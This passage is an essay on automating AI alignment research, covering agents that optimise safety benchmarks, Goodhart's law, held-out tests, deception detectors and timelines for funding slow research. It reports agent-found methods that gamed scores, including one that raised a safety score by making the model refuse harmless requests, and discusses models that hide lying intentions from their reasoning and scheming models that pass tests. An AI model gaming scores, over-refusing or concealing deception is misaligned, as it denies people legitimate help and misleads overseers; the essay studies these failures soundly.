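The comparison with people is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers never saw how their proposals performed and so couldn't revise them. The 28 researchers submitted 30 proposals covering seven of the failures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the proposals of six researchers averaged 20%. For three of the seven failures, every human proposal that passed the check on general capability scored zero or less. An agent whose method failed that check could repair it and try again, and the winning method was the best of about 150.

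The difference between the best proposals was much smaller. Anthropic says that Claude's best method for deception was 20% better than the best human one. Both had the same central idea, which was to train the model to give the same answers under pressure as it would without pressure. The experiment best measures the value of fast feedback, because a person with one attempt had ideas comparable to the agents', but the agents could find out which of theirs worked.

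In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It took about 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The agents were optimising the audit score itself, so the 65% has no independent check like the one used for the smaller models, though it looks much better than the result of the April trial on Sonnet 4.

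### What held-out tests can rule out

Chen and colleagues tested how much the variety of benchmarks mattered by giving one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it is reading. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third.

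They repeated this with jailbreaks and three separate teams. Every team raised its score on the benchmark it optimised, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero. A developer who looked only at the optimised benchmark would have concluded that all the models were much safer.

A method that had only learned the peculiarities of the benchmarks it was scored on would probably have failed on the held-out one, so success there is evidence against this kind of overfitting. The evidence is stronger the more the held-out benchmark differs from the originals. For prompt injection, the held-out test involved an AI agent using tools, which is quite different from the original tests. For power-seeking, it was another set of games from the same collection, so a method could pass by exploiting something that all the games share.

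The researchers also used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so it was no longer a fully independent test of the chosen method. They relied on the multi-turn audits as the independent test because they hadn't used those to select anything.

For two failures, they audited methods from different points on the leaderboard. The audit scores each model from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

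| Method's position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard gave nearly all the benefit that the winners did. The winners scored higher on the benchmark, but in the audit the deception winner did no better than the middling method, and the prompt injection winner did only slightly better. The method near the bottom for deception had a positive benchmark score but made the model worse than no training did.

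One would expect this if the benchmarks tracked the goal well at first and less well as the agents kept optimising. Chen and colleagues leave the question open, because four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the gains have stopped or only slowed.

The check on general capability was loose. At the sample sizes used, a method failed only if a capability score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, although all of them lowered scores for following instructions, five by about 10 to 12 points. Passing the check means that a method didn't wreck the model, but a developer would want to know much more before using a method that might lower a product's score by ten points.

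Held-out tests don't cover failures that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better on all the tests, including the held-out ones.

### Goodhart's law and the lie detector

Goodhart's law predicts that a score will stop tracking its goal when it is optimised, and part of the reason is luck. Suppose that 150 methods differ in real quality, that each score also contains random error, and that quality and error each have a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring method will be about 3.7 points above the average score, but only about 1.9 points better than the average method. The other half of its lead is luck, which a fresh test removes because the method's good luck doesn't carry over.

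DeepMind's example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions illustrates a worse problem. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 lies told by AI models, and in 950 of them the model openly states in its written reasoning that it should lie. One detector catches only the lies with these admissions and scores 95%. Another catches 80% of lies of every kind and scores 80%. A team that goes by the benchmark will choose the first detector, even though it would catch none of the lies of a model that keeps its intentions out of its reasoning, while the second would catch 80% of them.

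Before anyone optimised for the benchmark, the higher-scoring detectors among a dozen crude ones may also have been better at catching lies in general. This can stop being true when someone searches hard enough to find a detector that does very well on the common, easy cases and ignores the rest. A fresh test won't reveal the problem if the same people collect its examples in the same way, because most of the new lies will contain admissions too.

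In a longer run on a larger model in the August study, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring method got 48 on the combined safety score, while the best method that the researchers accepted got 22. The main difference was that the highest-scoring method made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Refusing is an easy way to look safe, and 69 of the 73 methods that the researchers rejected in that run failed the check for unnecessary refusals.

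The researchers caught the unnecessary refusals because they had expected them and had added a measure of them before the run began. Nobody had foreseen the tricks in the April experiment, which people discovered by reading what the agents had done.

### Noticing that a proxy has stopped working

The two experiments show that the score keeps rising while the proxy fails, so people watching the score have no reason to stop. The 2026 review of DeepMind's approach was therefore right to ask how researchers would notice a failing proxy.

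The audits of different leaderboard positions suggest a partial answer, which is to reserve one test that nobody optimises or uses to choose between methods. A team could apply this test at fixed checkpoints to methods with low, middling and high proxy scores. If proxy scores rise between two checkpoints but results on the reserved test don't improve, the team should stop optimising and find out why. The test becomes less independent each time the team uses it to choose a method, so the team would need several reserved tests or would have to replace them.

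A reserved test helps only if it is closer to the goal than the proxy is, and for deception there may be no such test. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and don't yet have enough. A model that says something false may be confused, playing a part or following an instruction. If the labels are doubtful, a team whose two tests disagree will know that something is wrong but not which test to believe.

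A safety score can also rise because models have become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability across many models, and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose with capability. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one without having done any safety research. The August experiment avoids the simplest form of this problem because it compares the same model before and after a short training run, and general capability mostly stayed level or fell. Anyone comparing one generation of models with the next still has to account for it.

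### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith thinks research with reliable feedback could help with research that lacks it. He expects people may need AI systems to do much of the alignment work, because there could be an enormous amount of it and human researchers are few and slow. His near-term goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building that AI should be easier than aligning a superintelligence, and that AI would then help align one.

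He is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. If researchers can tell whether an AI has done a task well, they can train it on that signal, or at least keep correcting its methods until it succeeds. He is less optimistic about automating conceptual research, such as working out threat models or judging whether a safety strategy makes sense.

He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve methods for checking everything else. Large numbers of automated researchers could test whether debate helps people judge difficult arguments, or whether a model trained to be careful on questions with known answers stays careful on questions without known answers. They could also improve interpretability and methods for detecting sabotage. People would then have better grounds for trusting an AI's conceptual work, even where they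 couldn't check each conclusion.

The two experiments support the first step of this plan, though only for an easy part of it. Weak-to-strong supervision is one of Carlsmith's examples of a task where success means a number goes up. In ordinary experimental science, researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean. In both studies, people chose the problem, the score and the test data before the agents started.

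Anthropic has a more direct version of the second step in mind. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train AI systems to judge research that people find hard to score. This would depend on the method carrying over from questions with known answers to questions without them. So far, methods carried over to new tasks have scored anywhere from 0.94 to below zero.

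*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gives reasons to expect the plan to go wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it. One reason is that agents learn to produce work that human reviewers approve of. Reviewers remove the mistakes they notice, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones they are bad at noticing. Agents may also make errors that no person would make and that reviewers wouldn't think to look for.

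The larger difficulty is combining the results. A company deciding whether to release a model has to turn many findings into one estimate of risk, and the findings may share a hidden flaw. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. It runs ten tests that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests depend on the same false assumption, so that a scheming model would pass every one. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a thousand more tests of the same type would barely lower it.

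Automated research makes this mistake easier to make. Agents built from the same model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce so many results that nobody can trace all the assumptions those results share. The overall conclusion could be badly wrong even if every finding is correct.

Chen and colleagues answer that their own task is comparatively safe to automate, because they evaluate each method with a benchmark rather than relying on a fallible person's judgement. But people still decided that the benchmarks measured the right things, after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each one, and somebody has to judge what a better score implies about a model in use. These judgements, made before and after the methods are tested, have a larger effect than a judgement about any single method would.

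Carlsmith accepts part of this. He says any argument for trusting an AI researcher will have to combine different kinds of evidence, which is conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of it themselves to get to an AI as good as the best human researchers. His critics think this step is among the hardest to check and that a mistake in it could lead to the release of a dangerous model. They mainly disagree about how much conceptual work people will have to do before they can safely hand any of it to AI.

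### Where the human effort goes

Even if both steps work, the second may limit the speed of the first. Suppose half of the work on a safety problem has a usable score, and agents make that half 100 times faster. If the other half takes as long as before, the whole project is only slightly less than twice as fast. Carlsmith hopes that progress on the first half will speed up the second. It could also slow the second half down, if people shift their effort to whatever agents can score.

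The low price of agents could encourage this. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that train the models. A funder who already prefers visible results, like those in Wentworth's account, could now buy many more of them for the same money. Work without a score would look even more expensive by comparison, though its value would be the same.

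*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns of a similar problem on a smaller scale. It describes two scoreboards for interpretability research, one for what people have learned about a model and one for whether a chosen number has improved. Both matter, but it argues that teams who try to use both will end up using only the second, because it is much easier to read.

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's change of course, one researcher suggested that the whole field of AI had already made the same change. He argued that researchers in the early decades were trying to understand how thinking works, and that with deep learning they set this aside to improve measures that were easier to read. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the past. If it is right, it supports both sides. Optimising scores gave researchers far more capable systems than understanding had, but it also left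 them with systems that nobody understands, which is why many of them are now worried.

Automated research could instead push people towards the neglected problems. If agents can produce a better sycophancy score overnight, researchers will no longer build careers on doing so, and they may move to questions that agents can't answer. Wen and colleagues give this as a reason for their work, arguing that well-defined problems take researchers' time away from vaguer and riskier ones. Yet they also conclude that the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting, and researchers who follow that advice will use the time they save to build more scores rather than to work on the vaguer problems.

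## Long horizons, early review and the time left

Some researchers think the most valuable safety work can't be scored, or even given a stated purpose, when it starts. Richard Ngo argued this in the comments under Google DeepMind's account of its change of direction. He objected to choosing projects by their theory of change, or by whether they would prove useful within ten years, because important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. He offered what he called a provocative version of the claim, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how mechanics or evolution would change the world.

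Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's wider AGI safety team, replied that the "vast, vast majority" of progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" work, meaning many modest improvements. Shah concluded that anyone who thinks such work can succeed should generally prefer it. Nanda agreed. He didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but he thought modest improvements could greatly reduce the risk, and that a big shift in thinking might either reduce it further or waste a lot of time.

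### Curiosity and incremental progress

Newton and Darwin are better examples against requiring researchers to state a purpose than against requiring them to test their ideas. Newton could compare his laws with the orbits of the planets without knowing how anyone would use them. DeepMind's team accepts a prediction like that as a proxy task, but it also wants the finding to advance an important goal, and Newton could not have shown that his laws would do so.

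Ngo later regretted the word "marginalist", because he had used it for two different complaints. One was about people who no longer try to make models more aligned and whose work matters mainly through politics. He included work on safety evaluations, "scary demos" and scenarios of the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenarios Ngo had included, answered that his plans seemed pretty ambitious to him. The other complaint was about people who do try to make models more aligned, but through engineering instead of science. By science, Ngo meant work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it succeeded, would let people know in advance that it had succeeded.

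Shah's examples of useful work included AI control, which aims to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, and monitoring models' written reasoning. He thought such methods could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would. His success criterion therefore allows for a reduction in risk that nobody can confirm, whereas Ngo's requires a result that people can recognise before they have to rely on it.

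Shah was also surprised that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50% while expecting so little from engineering. Shah assumed that a useful improvement multiplies the odds of success. An improvement that raises the odds by a fifth would lift a 50% chance of success to about 55%, but a 1% chance to only 1.2%. Someone who thinks the chance of success is near 50% should therefore expect many improvements to be worth making. Shah allowed for exceptions, such as a world where people can't tell which changes are improvements.

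That exception is close to Ngo's view. He said he was confused about whether RLHF, evaluations and almost all governance work were good or bad for the world. The only two areas he thought robustly good were mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. Shah thought every part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, though he agreed the scientific part was less likely to. He still expected engineering work as a whole to reduce the risk substantially.

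Ngo's retrospective *What just happened?* explains why he distrusts theories of change. A researcher can nearly always imagine some future in which her work helps, so ambition or pressure from an employer can lead her to pick the most convenient one. His examples include WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. John Schulman, who worked on it, argued that a model would be more honest if it could look things up, and several safety researchers joined him. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought billions of dollars into AI development.

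A proxy task wouldn't have prevented this. The browsing model could have passed any reasonable accuracy test and still faced the objection that it helped speed up AI. Ngo is partly relying on memory, since he joined OpenAI that year. People also dispute how much this line of work contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano, for example, doesn't think RLHF was very important to it.

Following curiosity is also risky. One reader replied to Ngo that curiosity had driven much of AI's progress, and that even safety researchers can do harm if they follow their interests without thinking about strategy.

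DeepMind's team had expected Ngo's objection and partly agreed with it. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven science to do, but they expect the field to do more of it than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. This is only an impression, and the team finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people are trying to reverse-engineer networks completely.

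The team describes the choice as exploring new directions or exploiting known ones, and says the hard part is working out which ideas are worth persisting with. Economists have studied the same choice in other fields, where they can count the results.

### What tolerance for early failure buys

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso modelled a worker who can use a familiar method with a known chance of success or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first but might turn out to be better. Her employer can't see which she chooses and can only decide how to reward the results.

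Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 10% of the time. The first attempt with it has a 34% chance of success. If the worker keeps the new method when that attempt succeeds and returns to the familiar one when it fails, each later attempt succeeds 58% of the time on average. Compared with using the familiar method throughout, she loses an expected 0.16 successes on the first attempt and gains 0.08 on each later one, so trying the new method is better if she has more than three attempts total.

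Now suppose she is a researcher whose funder renews her grant only if the first attempt succeeds. She has a 50% chance of renewal with the familiar method and a 34% chance with the new one. She will probably choose the familiar method, even if she would have had time for ten attempts.

Manso concluded that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for long-run success. The worker also needs timely feedback to know when to return to the familiar method. Short feedback loops are therefore compatible with long-term funding that tolerates early failure. A researcher can learn from a two-week trial that her idea failed and still keep her grant.

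Florian Ederer and Manso tested part of this in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), an experiment where people ran a simulated lemonade stand. Some earned a share of the profits throughout the game, and others earned a share only in the second half. The second group explored more and was more likely to find the best strategy. But the players saw their profits after every round, and safety researchers rarely have such a good measure of how well their work is going.

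The best-known evidence from real research concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US funder of biomedical science. In the 1990s it appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction and was lenient at the first renewal. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, usually lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and ended if they were not renewed.

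Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes and had NIH funding. They weighted the second group to resemble the first and tracked how each scientist's output changed over time. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%.

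The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. This makes it less likely that HHMI had simply picked people who were about to do well, since that wouldn't explain the extra weak papers. It suggests that the scientists took more risks.

HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, however, so it may have noticed promise that their publication records didn't show. It also gave them more money and prestige, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of a longer term. HHMI's reviewers gave the scientists detailed feedback, so the study compares two kinds of review rather than review with being left alone for five years.

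The result is hard to apply to AI safety because HHMI chose people with strong records in a field whose experts could recognise good work. Most safety researchers don't have such a record, and experts in AI safety disagree about which work is good. The study better supports giving freedom to a proven group like Lindsey's than giving it to everyone. DeepMind's team makes much the same exception.

A small field also gets fewer chances at a breakthrough. Suppose one long appointment in 50 leads to a breakthrough, and more patient funding raises that to one in 25. A field with 500 appointments could then expect about 20 breakthroughs instead of ten. In a field with ten appointments, the chance of at least one breakthrough would rise from 18% to 34%, so patient funding would still be worthwhile, but the field would most likely have no breakthroughs.

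Even successful work can look unsuccessful for years. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied the research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science database. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely combinations. About 11% of the papers made at least one new combination.

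Wang and colleagues found that the most novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% in their field over the 15 years after publication, but less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. The novel papers' citation counts also varied more. A funder who judged these papers by their early citations would have undervalued them as a group.

This supports part of Wentworth's complaint about funding, but an unusual list of references doesn't prove that a paper is original, and originality isn't the same as working on the hard part of a problem. The study measures recognition, which can come long after a result is usable. A developer could adopt a safety method the week it appeared, before anyone had cited it, if she noticed it and believed it worked.

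In machine learning, that delay is sometimes short. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists discoveries about how networks work that led to better networks. For example, researchers found "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, and others used the finding to design better models of a different type. These cases weaken the claim that basic research on networks needs decades to become useful. But the list includes only successes, and several of them made AI more capable without making it safer, a risk Ngo worries about.

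### What quick scores teach

The statistician David Donoho offers evidence for the other side in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). He credits much of machine learning's progress to the common task framework, in which competitors get the same training data and prediction problem, and a neutral referee scores their entries on test data they can't see.

Donoho bases his history on work by the linguist Mark Liberman. In the 1960s, influential critics accused people working on machine translation and speech recognition of fooling themselves and their funders, and American government funding collapsed. It recovered in the 1980s, when the defence research agency DARPA began to require teams to compete on shared tasks with an agreed score, so a funder could pay for the research without having to trust the researchers' own account of their progress. Error rates then fell steadily.

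That history has no comparison group. Computers became faster and data more plentiful over the same period, and people remember the contests that led to progress. The tasks also suited the method, because a person can transcribe a recording and use the transcript to mark a machine's version. Nobody can yet write an equivalent answer key for testing whether a powerful model is secretly disloyal.

AI safety can still use the method for parts of a problem, as ARC does in its contest on random networks. A shared task may be especially valuable in a small field, where a few admired people can influence what everyone else works on. After DeepMind's announcement, one long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability said the approach was dominant partly because of a culture of "genius worship". With a neutral score, an unknown researcher can show that an admired one is wrong, but only about what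 the score measures.

Researchers still have to choose their questions by judgement. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on when people should trust such judgement. The situation has to contain reliable cues about what will happen, and the expert needs long practice with quick and clear feedback to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

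Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he was infecting them. His predictions kept coming true, which seemed to confirm his method. A funder can make a milder version of this mistake if she judges her taste by whether the people she funds go on to publish, since her money helps them do so.

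Kahneman and Klein add that an expert's intuition may be reliable for one part of her job and unreliable for another, and that she may not notice the boundary. An interpretability researcher who has run several hundred experiments may be good at guessing which intervention will change a model's behaviour. She has had no comparable practice at guessing which threat models are true, because she has not yet been able to check her guesses against a catastrophe.

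DeepMind's team suggests that a researcher whose explorations repeatedly turn up nothing she can validate should work on something with a clear proxy task for a while, because the skills she gains will help her explore later. She would get more practice, since someone who runs two-week trials sees many results in a year, while someone on a five-year project may learn from only a few large ones in a career. It is much less clear whether the skill carries over to choosing important problems.

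Kahneman and Klein were reviewing other people's research, and many of their examples come from jobs in which people repeatedly make similar decisions. Their argument implies that people who choose slow projects, and funders who choose between them, should expect their intuitions about the long term to be poor, however good they are at running experiments, but it doesn't show that slow research is bad.

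### How many years are left

Patience also carries a risk that HHMI didn't face. If a safety project produces its main result after people have built and lost control of a dangerous AI, the result comes too late to help. The right balance between quick and slow work therefore depends on when that might happen, which nobody knows.

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of general AI differ by more than twenty years. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed estimates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a more demanding kind. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a median of 2050 from its experts and 2047 from people with strong forecasting records. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. They are also based on a stricter definition, under which AI has to outperform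 professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI.

These forecasts give a reasonable range for a calculation, but none gives the exact deadline for safety research. A weaker system might do irreversible harm before anyone calls it AGI, or developers might keep control of an AGI long enough to go on learning from it.

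If the deadline has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and the median is M years away, then a project lasting L years has a 2^(−L/M) chance of finishing in time. For a ten-year project, that chance is 3% if the median is two years away, 31% if it is six and 75% if it is 24.

A researcher who chose half-year projects instead would finish some of them before the deadline. With a median of two years until the deadline, she could expect to complete about five in the same ten-year period, compared with 20 if there were no deadline. The table shows how many quick successes one slow success would have to be worth for the two choices to be equally good, assuming every completed project is equally likely to succeed.

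| Median time to the deadline | Needed for a three-year project | Needed for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 164 |
| 6 years | 7 | 37 |
| 24 years | 6 | 23 |
| No deadline | 6 | 20 |

A short deadline makes ten-year projects very hard to justify but has much less effect on three-year ones. Even if the median forecast for AGI is two years away, a success that takes three years has to be worth only ten quick ones to justify the project, compared with six if there were no deadline. Expecting AGI soon is therefore a good reason to avoid a decade of theory, but a weak reason to reject a project just because it takes more than a few months. Someone who expects AGI in the middle of the century should plan almost as if there were no deadline.

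The best mix for a whole field depends on how quickly each kind of work runs out of good projects. Suppose a ten-year success is worth 40 quick ones, and the value of each kind of work rises with the square root of the number of people doing it, so that four times as many people produce twice as much. The best share of researchers on ten-year projects is about 6% if the median time left is two years, 54% if it is six years and 75% if it is 24 years. These shares would change a lot with different assumptions, but in all three cases some people should do each kind of work, because the first few projects of either kind are the most valuable.

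Someone who can't decide between the forecasts shouldn't simply average the two results. Suppose they give equal weight to medians of two and 24 years. A ten-year project then has a 39% chance of finishing in time, and its success has to be worth about 29 quick successes. That is much closer to the 23 for the long forecast than to the 164 for the short one, because most of a slow project's value comes from futures where there is time to finish it.

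Short deadlines arguably deserve more weight than that. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each success may matter more. If every success is worth three times as much in the short case, the figure rises from 29 to about 39.

The calculation also assumes that an unfinished project is worth nothing. ARC, for example, could leave behind partial methods or a clearly stated problem, and automated researchers might complete the work much faster than people could. If so, slow theoretical work becomes more attractive under short deadlines, provided people can still check the results. Researchers could prepare for this by writing down at each checkpoint what someone else would need to continue.

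A pause in AI development might push back the deadline. Another person in the discussion of DeepMind's post thought that safety researchers dismissed this idea too readily, since large political changes often look impossible until they happen. If a pause moved the median from two years to six, a ten-year project would have to be worth 37 quick successes to be justified, down from 164, while a three-year project would have to be worth seven, down from ten. The case for the slowest research therefore depends partly on whether governments and companies can agree to a pause.
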